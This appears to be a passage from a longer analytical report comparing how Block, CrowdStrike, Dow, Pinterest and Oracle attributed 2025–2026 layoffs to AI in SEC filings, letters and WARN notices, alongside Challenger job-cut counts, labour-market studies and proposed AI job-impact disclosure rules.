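Block owns the payment services Square and Cash App. On 26 February 2026 its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that business was going well and that he was cutting jobs because "intelligence tools" had changed how to build and run a company. He said Block was "already seeing it internally" and that a much smaller team with these tools could do more and better work. He also predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year.

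The same day, Block furnished the letter to the SEC, rather than filing it, as an attachment to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Item 2.05 of the 8-K requires a company to describe a restructuring, the circumstances that led to it, and its estimated cost. Block wrote there that the plan was designed "to better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities", and didn't mention AI. The body of the 8-K mentions AI only in the standard warning about forward-looking statements, where Block listed the expected benefits of AI tools among the things that might turn out differently.

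In its annual report, filed the same day, Block repeated the phrase about aligning its structure and added that it expected "increased reliance on automation, proactive intelligence capabilities and AI tools". It warned that its ability to operate with fewer people would depend partly on how well those tools worked, and that they might not raise productivity as expected.

Dorsey presented AI's effect as something he had observed, while Block's annual report treated it largely as a forecast. Both can be true if some teams had already become faster but nobody yet knew whether the whole company could run with 40% fewer people. In that case, Block made many of the cuts based on what it expected AI to do.

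In an interview with Fortune (2026), Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said a risk model that used to take a full quarter to build had taken a fraction of that time with AI tools, which gave managers confidence in smaller teams. She also said top management had set no percentage target, and that managers had built their own plans around keeping Block's services reliable, compliant and growing. Her account makes the decision sound more careful than an across-the-board cut, but one risk model is little evidence for eliminating 4,000 jobs.

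Block had reasons to shrink besides AI. According to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026), it had been restructuring since 2024 as its stock lagged, and had cut jobs repeatedly, often based on performance reviews. Tech Brew (2026) reported that opinion was divided on whether the February announcement was a serious warning sign or a prime example of AI washing.

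### An earlier case at CrowdStrike

In May 2025, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced about 500 job cuts, or 5% of its staff. CRN's *CrowdStrike To Cut 500 Jobs, Focus On ‘Highest-Impact Opportunities’* reported that the company told the SEC its plan would "yield greater efficiencies". The filing included a letter from its chief executive, George Kurtz.

The letter was more specific about AI. Kurtz wrote that AI "flattens our hiring curve" and "drives efficiencies across both the front and back office", in a passage quoted by OODA Loop's *CrowdStrike announces 5% job cuts, says AI is ‘reshaping every industry’*. The Next Web's distinction between filings and what executives say elsewhere is weak, because this letter was part of a securities filing and executives' messages to investors or staff often reach the SEC as attachments.

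Kurtz's claim is still weaker than Oracle's, because a flatter hiring curve means that a company adds people more slowly as it grows, not that it eliminates existing jobs. AI was also only one of three factors in the letter, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The other two were strong market demand and the expansion of sales and customer support teams, neither of which is a usual reason for layoffs. Financial trouble would be a more common reason, and CyberScoop reported that CrowdStrike went from a profit of $89.3 million to a loss of $19.3 million in its latest fiscal year, even though revenue grew 29%.

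### Weaker claims at Dow and Pinterest

On 29 January 2026, the chemical company Dow announced about 4,500 job cuts, equal to 13% of its 34,600 employees. Oracle's net reduction was also 13%. In Item 2.05 of its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Dow wrote that it wanted to simplify how it operates, reduce costs and grow faster, but it didn't mention AI.

Dow mentions AI further down in the filing, in a press release that it reproduced in full. The company aimed to add at least $2 billion to its operating earnings (before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), "in part by utilizing AI and automation". It expected about two-thirds of the benefit to come from productivity and a third from growth, but it didn't estimate AI's contribution or connect AI to any of the 4,500 job cuts.

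Dow's chief executive, Jim Fitterling, also referred in the release to a "prolonged trough" in the industry. Dow had already been cutting jobs for a year, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The company announced about 1,500 job cuts in January 2025 and the closure of three European plants, which employed 800 people, that July. AI therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for the new round, and Dow didn't say it was.

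On 27 January 2026, Pinterest, which runs an image-sharing platform, announced that it would cut less than 15% of its workforce. Its SEC filing, as quoted by Interactive Brokers, gave reasons "including but not limited to reallocating resources to AI-focused roles and teams" and prioritizing AI-powered products. Pinterest had 5,205 employees in September 2025, so the plan affected fewer than 780 people, as Deccan Chronicle's *Pinterest to Cut ‘Less Than 15%’ of Staff Amid AI Push* calculated.

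By this account, Pinterest was cutting some jobs to pay for others. It did not claim that AI had taken over anyone's work, although some of the new roles were meant to "drive AI adoption", which could lead to that later. Readers would miss this difference if a news report simply listed Pinterest and Block as companies that cut jobs "because of AI".

Oracle made a similar claim in a statement to CNBC, quoted by CXM, saying that as its cloud and AI businesses grew, it would "continually balance our resources" and restructure its development group to have the right people for those products. Oracle was describing AI there as a growing business that needs staff, which is compatible with its statement in the annual report that adopting AI technology reduced its workforce.

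The table groups the statements by what each company claimed. Block and Dow appear twice or more because their wording changed between documents.

| Claim | Company and date | Job cuts | Document | Wording on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has already reduced the need for staff | Oracle, June 2026 | No count of layoffs (headcount fell by 21,000, or 13%) | 10-K | "have resulted, and may continue to result, in reductions to our workforce" |
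| | Block, February 2026 | Over 4,000 (about 40%) | Shareholder letter, furnished with an 8-K | "A significantly smaller team, using the tools we're building, can do more" |
| | CrowdStrike, May 2025 | About 500 (5%) | Chief executive's letter, included with an 8-K | "AI flattens our hiring curve" |
| The company expects AI to help | Block, February 2026 | More than 40% | 10-K | "increased reliance on automation, proactive intelligence capabilities and AI tools" |
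| | Dow, January 2026 | About 4,500 (13%) | Press release inside an 8-K | "in part by utilizing AI and automation" |
| Resources are moving to AI | Pinterest, January 2026 | Under 15% (fewer than 780) | 8-K | "reallocating resources to AI-focused roles and teams" |
| AI is not mentioned | Block, February 2026 | More than 40% | 8-K, Item 2.05 | None |
| | Dow, January 2026 | About 4,500 (13%) | 8-K, Item 2.05 | None |

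### Was Oracle the most candid?

Of the five companies, Oracle was the most explicit about cause in a formal description of its business. It wrote in its annual report that adopting AI had already reduced its workforce. Block's letter is just as clear but has a lower legal status. CrowdStrike wrote about hiring, Dow about earnings and Pinterest about priorities.

Oracle was the least open about numbers. The other four companies all announced roughly how many jobs they planned to cut, or at least an upper limit, at about the time they explained why. Oracle's lack of a count seems to be unusual among companies that announce cuts, since Everything-PR's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) found that 48 of 50 company messages about layoffs gave a number. (A study of announcements will naturally miss many companies that prefer not to announce anything, so the true share is probably lower.)

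Block was more candid than Oracle about how many jobs it was cutting and why. Dorsey gave the number and the reason in the same letter, on the day of the announcement. Readers may doubt his reason, but they can tell which job cuts it is meant to explain, while Oracle's readers can't tell which cuts its statement about AI refers to.

Part of the difference in tense comes from timing. Oracle published its annual report after a year of cuts, so it could describe what had happened. Block filed its report on the day it announced its layoffs, before it could know whether they had worked. Block's next annual report, due in early 2027, will allow a fairer comparison because the company will have operated with the smaller workforce for most of a year. If Dorsey was right, Block should be able to replace "expect" with a description of what the tools did.

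Oracle also named AI in an unusual place, its annual report. The passages the press quoted from its earlier layoff emails didn't mention AI. Block, CrowdStrike and Dow promoted AI in a letter or press release and used blander language in the formal description of their plans.

### How common is this wording?

The best available count comes from *Myths and reality* by Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software. Orgvue analyzed the 10-Ks that 475 Fortune 500 companies had filed since 2022, leaving out companies that don't file one, such as private companies. It recorded which companies reported a restructuring, what reasons they gave, and every reference to AI.

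Of these companies, 52% reported a restructuring in 2025. They mentioned AI or automation in fewer than 10% of the restructurings. Cost reduction or a simpler organization was a reason in 73%, a change of markets or locations in 24%, and a merger or the sale of a business in 13%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because a restructuring can have several reasons.

52% of 475 is about 247 companies. If each had one restructuring, fewer than 25 of them mentioned AI or automation. The number that made a claim as strong as Oracle's is probably much smaller, because the count could include passing references like Dow's and automation such as warehouse robots. This supports the press claim that such disclosures are rare, at least for 2025.

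The count is weaker evidence about 2026, because most of the reports in it came out before Block's and Oracle's, and companies may have become more willing to name AI since then. In December 2025, *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a similar finding from Goldman Sachs, which considered AI's role in layoffs across the economy modest and unproven. That finding doesn't cover the later cuts either.

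The count is also a poor guide to what caused the restructurings. Orgvue's vice president Steve Kelly told HR Dive that many people associate AI with workforce reductions, but that 10-Ks "expose that narrative". Block's filings give good reason to doubt this. Its Item 2.05 disclosure gave no indication that AI was involved in the cuts, while its chief executive told shareholders in a letter that AI was the main reason. Either the chief executive exaggerated or the formal description left out something important, and counting keywords can't show which. Orgvue also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies need better workforce planning rather than quick cuts based on AI.

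General mentions of AI have become routine. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compared filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025 and found that the average number of passages about AI in a 10-K rose from 1.2 to 8.4. Passages that describe a company actually using AI also increased, from 0.3 to 1.3 per report, but their share of all AI passages fell from 26% to 15%, a decline of 11 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 18).

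Many of the other passages warn about risks from AI. Bloomberg's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found that mentions of AI in the 10-Ks of S&P 500 companies increasingly appeared among the risk factors. In Orgvue's sample, 94% of companies listed AI as a possible risk, but only 27% described a specific use of it in their own operations.

Companies often mention AI in the part of the filing where Oracle's sentence appears, but Oracle's sentence is unusual because it describes an effect that had already happened. It may still be too general to count as a specific use of AI under a strict test.

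### Why do companies differ?

The best-supported explanation is that companies write differently for different documents. Block described the same layoffs on the same day in a letter, an 8-K and a 10-K, and made three different claims about AI. Dow made two within a single 8-K. Each comparison involves one company and one set of cuts, so differences in AI use can't explain the change in wording. The document's purpose and legal risks probably explain it. A letter has to persuade shareholders that a plan is good, whereas lawyers can reuse a phrase about "strategic priorities" for almost any restructuring.

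Oracle doesn't contradict this, because its legal reason for naming AI in a risk factor didn't apply to its layoff emails.

#### Investors

Companies may also name AI because they expect investors to like it, and Block is the main example. Its shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the day after the announcement, according to Kurtenbach (2026). Dorsey openly made a case to investors, writing that Block would be "significantly more valuable as a smaller, faster, intelligence-native company".

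But the share price doesn't show how much investors cared about AI. In the same letter, Block reported that gross profit had grown 24% in the last quarter and raised its 2026 forecast, which included a 54% rise in adjusted operating income. Cutting 40% of the staff also saves a lot of money whatever the reason. A researcher would have to compare many similar layoffs with and without an AI explanation to separate these effects.

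Investors reacted less favorably to other companies' announcements. Pinterest's shares fell 9.6% on the day of its announcement, and PPC Land (2026) reported doubts about whether AI could protect it from competition with Meta and TikTok. Dow's shares fell 2% before the market opened. Investors may have distinguished between a company that promised to save money with AI and one that planned to spend more on it, but three cases are too few to tell.

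The broader claim that markets reward AI layoffs has little support. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X*, a 2026 study of social media posts, states that such announcements often raise share prices, but relies on a news report for this. The study also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that technology executives frequently use AI as cover for layoffs they would have made anyway. Altman is well placed to hear about this, but he didn't name the companies in the passage, and he has his own reasons for not wanting the public to blame AI for layoffs.

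#### Staff, customers and politicians

A company might keep quiet about AI to avoid upsetting its employees, since layoffs cause tension. *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Pinterest fired two employees who had built a tool for tracking its job cuts. Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs and then another 16,000 three months later. Its head of personnel, Beth Galetti, assured staff that a new round every few months was "not our plan", according to Fortune (2026).

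These examples show that employees worry about layoffs, but not that companies hide AI's role because of that worry. CrowdStrike is a counterexample, because Kurtz named AI in a letter to employees. Oracle may have left AI out of its emails because employees worry about layoffs, or because it wanted to keep the emails short and legally safe.

Some evidence suggests companies worry that AI could hurt their reputations. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 38% of S&P 500 companies listed reputational risks from AI in their 10-Ks (Fortune, 2025). But most of these risks involved problems like disappointing AI projects, chatbots that make things up, and privacy breaches. Public anger about job losses wasn't among the examples. Fear of politicians could also plausibly explain the five companies' wording, but none of them gave it as a reason, and few companies would admit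 to it.

#### Companies that sell AI

Block, CrowdStrike and Pinterest all offer products that use AI, so they could have the same sales motive as Oracle for promoting it. Part of Kurtz's letter reads like advertising, such as the claim that AI "has always been foundational to how we operate". Dow makes chemicals, and its statement about AI was one of the vaguest of the five.

Oracle, Block and CrowdStrike may instead write more about AI's effect on jobs because the effect is larger at those companies than at a chemical plant. They employ many programmers, and AI coding tools are among the most useful AI tools a company can buy. Pinterest also doesn't fit the sales explanation very well, because it has AI products to promote but never claimed that AI was doing its employees' work.

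## What can company disclosures tell the public about AI and employment?

Oracle did not say how many jobs it lost to AI, so researchers cannot include it in a total of such losses. Its statement is more useful as a lead, because it identifies a large employer where AI has already reduced the workforce. Researchers can look for the same cuts in other records, mainly layoff notices, counts of announced job cuts and payroll data.

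### Layoff notices

The federal WARN Act covers employers with 100 or more employees. They must give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 people at one location, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025). A layoff of fewer than 500 people requires notice only if it also affects at least a third of the site's workforce. A company can therefore lay off many people from a large campus, or a few from each of many offices, without giving federal notice. California and Washington have similar laws without the one-third test, which may be why so many of Oracle's notices come from those two states.

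Most notices reveal little about causes. The Maryland Department of Labor's *2026 WARN/ESA Log/Other Dislocations* (2026), a typical example, lists each employer's industry code and location, the number of employees, the date, and whether the event is a plant closure or a mass layoff, but has no column for the reason. In Washington, employers must also give job titles and state whether they are relocating the work or contracting it out, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. Information about contracting would be useful in Oracle's case, because its services business spent more on contractors and less on its own staff.

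Oracle's notices from spring 2026 covered 1,828 people in four states. The table combines two LayoffTracker pages, *Oracle America Inc layoffs in 2026* (2026) and *Oracle layoffs in 2026* (2026).

| State | Employees | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| California (four notices) | 702 | 1 June |
| Missouri | 539 | 26 May |
| Washington | 491 | 1 June |
| New York (two notices) | 96 | 1 July |

Only the Missouri layoffs took effect before Oracle's fiscal year closed, so the headcount of 141,000 may still include the other 1,289 people.

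The Missouri notice also provides some evidence about Oracle Health. In a letter dated 31 March, Oracle (2026) told the state that it would lay off 539 employees at its Kansas City campus, in the area where Cerner had its headquarters. That is only 5% to 7% of the 8,000 to 10,000 job losses that TD Cowen estimated for the division. The estimate could still be right, since the notice covers one site and many of the division's employees worked elsewhere.

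warnact-io's *Oracle Layoffs* lists 19 layoff notices covering 2,629 workers, filed between May 2025 and April 2026. That equals 29% of the 9,000 by which Oracle's US workforce shrank in fiscal 2026. The notices count layoffs, while the 9,000 is a net reduction, but the notices clearly missed much of the decline. They also exclude the net loss of 12,000 jobs in other countries, where the US notice law doesn't apply.

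Even the number of notices is hard to get from tracking sites, so a reliable total has to come from the states' own records. The WARN Act Database lists only nine Oracle notices, covering 997 people, although its list goes back to 2023. US WARN layoff notices' *Oracle America* gives 475 employees for the Washington layoffs instead of 491. LayoffTracker lists the Missouri notice under a slightly different company name, so a search for "Oracle America Inc" misses it.

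Oracle described its layoffs to Washington State as a "reduction in force and other terminations", a phrase that doesn't explain why it cut the jobs, according to RTÉ's *Oracle begins layoffs affecting thousands, CNBC reports*. *Oracle cuts 359 Washington jobs in latest AI-driven layoffs* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the company announced another 359 job cuts in the state in September, many of them in technical engineering and management. Job titles can show which occupations a company is cutting, but they aren't enough to justify calling the layoffs "AI-driven", as the headline does.

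### New York asks about automation

New York is the first state to ask employers whether technology contributed to a layoff. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025 to collect data on technology's impact on workers, according to Clark and Foreman's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. Since March 2025, the state's layoff notice form has had a checkbox for "technological innovation or automation", and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. New York's law also covers smaller layoffs than the federal law does. It applies to employers with as few as 50 employees and can cover layoffs of 25 people.

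The National Law Review reported that in roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed its layoffs to AI or automation. The question was only whether technology contributed to the layoffs. It is hard to believe that it contributed to none of them when so many employers elsewhere were publicly attributing job cuts to AI.

One likely reason is embarrassment. Briefly's *No Company Has Admitted to Replacing Workers With AI in New York* notes that companies have celebrated handing repetitive tasks to AI, but risk their reputations if they say they are replacing people. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human resources software company, made the same point in an interview excerpted in Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). A more innocent explanation is that companies can take years to reorganize around a new technology,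 so the manager who fills in the form may see a reorganization rather than automation.

Oracle had to answer the question when it filed a notice on 2 April 2026 for 62 employees in Westchester County. LayoffTracker lists another 34 at the same place, Valhalla. The count of 160 companies dates from about the same time, so it doesn't show how Oracle answered, and the tracking sites don't record the answers. If Oracle left the box empty, that wouldn't contradict its annual report, because those 96 job cuts may have had nothing to do with AI. But the New York form is a rare case where the company had to address AI's role in specific layoffs, so a researcher with copies of the two notices could learn something that isn't in the 10-K.

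### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

Most news reports on AI layoffs use figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help laid-off employees find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Employers cited AI for 20,992 job cuts in November 2026, 28% of the month's total, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the year's AI-attributed cuts to 142,393, up 160% from the same period of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% to 21%.

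AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Government cuts fell 92%, which accounts for more than half of the drop. If the total had stayed at the 2025 level, AI's share would be 12% rather than 21%.

The monthly numbers also depend heavily on a few big announcements. In October, employers cited AI for only 1,265 cuts. In November, Procter & Gamble announced plans to eliminate 20% to 30% of its product supply jobs by 2030, and Human Resources Director reported that AI was one of the reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan may well account for most of November's AI figure, although the cuts would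 take several years and AI was only one reason for them.

Challenger doesn't check whether the stated reasons are true, and some announced cuts never happen. It also seems to assign each cut to one main reason, since it adds the totals for AI and for economic conditions together without overlap. This method poorly represents a layoff with several causes, as Oracle's probably had.

It is unclear whether Challenger counted Oracle's layoffs, which began on 31 March, two days before Challenger published its report for the month. Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* gives the March total for all technology companies as 18,720, so Challenger can't have included TD Cowen's estimate of up to 30,000 for Oracle. It may have used a lower figure or counted the layoffs in a later month.

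The layoffs are even less likely to be in Challenger's AI category, because Oracle did not name AI as a cause until June and gave no number that Challenger could have added. The AI count can therefore omit layoffs that a company describes vaguely, while immediately including cuts that another company has only planned for 2030.

Employers publicly linked 142,393 job cuts to AI in eleven months, or about 13,000 a month. That is less than 1% of the roughly 1.7 million US layoffs and discharges that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for a typical month of 2025. The true number of AI-related layoffs could be much higher or lower.

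### What economists find without asking companies

Economists can avoid relying on companies' stated reasons for job cuts by comparing jobs that AI could do with jobs that it couldn't. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with monthly records from ADP, a large US payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, followed employment by age group, and adjusted for shocks to individual companies so that one employer's bad year wouldn't look like an effect of AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not show a similar decline.

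The main doubt about this result is whether AI caused the decline. Young programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, but technology companies also hired unusually heavily during the pandemic, then cut back when interest rates rose. Adjusting for company-wide shocks doesn't isolate AI's effect if companies reduced junior hiring specifically for reasons unrelated to AI.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The Danish study has better data on who used AI than the American one, which infers exposure from occupation.

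Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, used a monthly household survey to measure how quickly people across the whole US economy moved between occupations after the release of ChatGPT. They compared this with earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet, and found no discernible disruption after 33 months.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so their employment could fall by 13% without much effect on national figures. Denmark also has different labor institutions, and the Danish study measured chatbots rather than the coding agents that companies like Oracle now use. All three studies rely on data from 2025 or earlier, and the tools have improved so much since then that the studies are a weak guide to 2026.

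In December, CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reported that several unnamed studies had found no mass unemployment from AI so far, but had found relatively high layoff rates at large companies that had adopted AI and stronger effects on people early in their careers. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reported that new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen to 181,000, the lowest since 1969.

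Low unemployment claims are good evidence against a large wave of layoffs, but they can't rule out an effect on hiring. A graduate who never gets a first job doesn't appear in layoff notices and usually can't claim benefits. *Washington state tech layoffs are second highest in the country* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, considers the lack of hiring the bigger adjustment in technology.

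The national data can't confirm or refute Oracle's statement, because a fall of 9,000 in its US workforce is too small to detect among about 160 million workers. But the method used with the ADP records could work with Oracle's own employment records. If the number of junior programmers at the company had fallen much more than the number of senior ones, or of junior staff in jobs less exposed to AI, that would be evidence of an AI effect independent of management's explanation.

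### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

The most direct proposal is a US Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced on 5 November 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), public companies and federal agencies would have to report to the Department of Labor within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The Department would also decide which private companies to include. Each report would cover the United States only, and give the number of:

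- people laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people hired because of AI
- positions left unfilled because AI had taken over the work
- people in retraining because of AI

In each case the effect must be "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill doesn't define. The bill also includes no penalty for companies that fail to report or that report incorrect numbers. The Department would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days after each quarter ends, but it is unclear whether readers could see figures for individual companies.

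The Senate bill was still in committee in September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. Representative Steven Horsford has put forward a nearly identical text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), dated 30 April. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated in August, listed only one AI law as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent.

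### The SEC's choices

The SEC could get similar information through annual reports. In December 2025, its Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their internal operations separately from those on customers. The SEC doesn't have to follow the committee's recommendations.

This would have helped with one gap in Oracle's filing, the lack of a definition of "AI technologies". Oracle still might not have reported a number of jobs, because it could have decided that the effect wasn't material or described it only in words.

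The SEC's leadership has been moving toward less disclosure. In January 2026, chair Paul Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K, which governs both risk factors and employee figures, to cut immaterial information. Shorter risk factors would be easier to read, but Oracle's only direct statement that AI had reduced its workforce appeared in a risk factor, and the public knows the workforce fell by 21,000 only because the company reports its headcount. If the SEC relaxed both requirements, future reports might omit both kinds of information.

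### Should reporting be compulsory?

In *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025), Warner argues for the bill on the grounds that good policy starts with good data. Hawley cited predictions that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The data would be just as useful to people who doubt such predictions, because they could show that the fears were exaggerated. Compulsory reports would also include companies that don't currently disclose this information, and every company would use the same categories.

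The main objection is that the reports might be wrong. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, which reviews six federal bills, questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. It also warns that governments could waste resources by overreacting to fears of job loss, or leave workers without support by preparing too little. New York's experience strengthens the objection, because official-looking zeros from hundreds of companies could mislead policymakers more than no data would. Companies would also bear some cost, and might describe AI projects as ordinary reorganizations to avoid reporting them.

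Attributing job cuts to AI is sometimes easier than critics suggest. Suppose a company has 20 support agents who handle 1,000 requests a day. It loses a tenth of its customers and introduces a chatbot that resolves half of all requests. That leaves 450 requests a day, enough work for nine agents, so the company cuts 11 jobs.

To find AI's share of the job cuts, the company can work out how many people it would need without the chatbot. It would need 18 people to handle 900 requests, so the lost customers account for two of the cuts and the chatbot for nine. If the company counts the chatbot's effect first, the chatbot accounts for ten cuts and the lost customers for one. Either way, the company could honestly report that most of the cuts were due to AI.

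This works because support requests are easy to count. Software development is harder to measure, since a smaller team may produce more code but less of what customers want. Measurement is harder still when a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work. The Senate bill covers layoffs due to "replacement or automation", so a company could argue that such cuts are covered or that they aren't. Cuts made to pay for data centers would fall outside the definition.

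A rule could make the answers more reliable by requiring companies to record, before a layoff, which tasks AI had taken over and which tool was used. A year later, the companies could report how many of the positions they had refilled or given to contractors. A regulator could verify these records much more easily than a ticked box on a form.

The table shows which facts missing from Oracle's annual report each source or proposal would supply.

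| Missing fact | WARN notices | New York's question | Senate bill | Advice to the SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total layoffs | Only larger US layoffs | Only larger layoffs in New York | No | No |
| Layoffs due to AI | No | Yes or no for each notice | US number | Perhaps, if material |
| Vacancies left unfilled because of AI | No | No | US number | Perhaps, if material |
| Affected roles | Job titles in Washington | No AI-specific breakdown | Industry code only | No |
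| Meaning of "AI" | No | Name of the technology | Legal definition | Company's definition |
| New hires | No | No | Only those due to AI | No |
| Work moved to contractors | Yes, in Washington | No | No | No |

The Senate bill would fill the most important gap, but only for the United States, where Oracle had 49,000 of its 141,000 employees. It would also depend on Oracle's own judgment of what was "substantially due" to AI.

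A simpler rule would require companies to publish their layoffs, resignations and new hires by type of job and country. Nobody would have to decide what caused each departure, and auditors could check the figures against payroll records. Outsiders would still have to estimate AI's share of the job cuts, but for Oracle they could start from the number of layoffs instead of a net reduction of 21,000.
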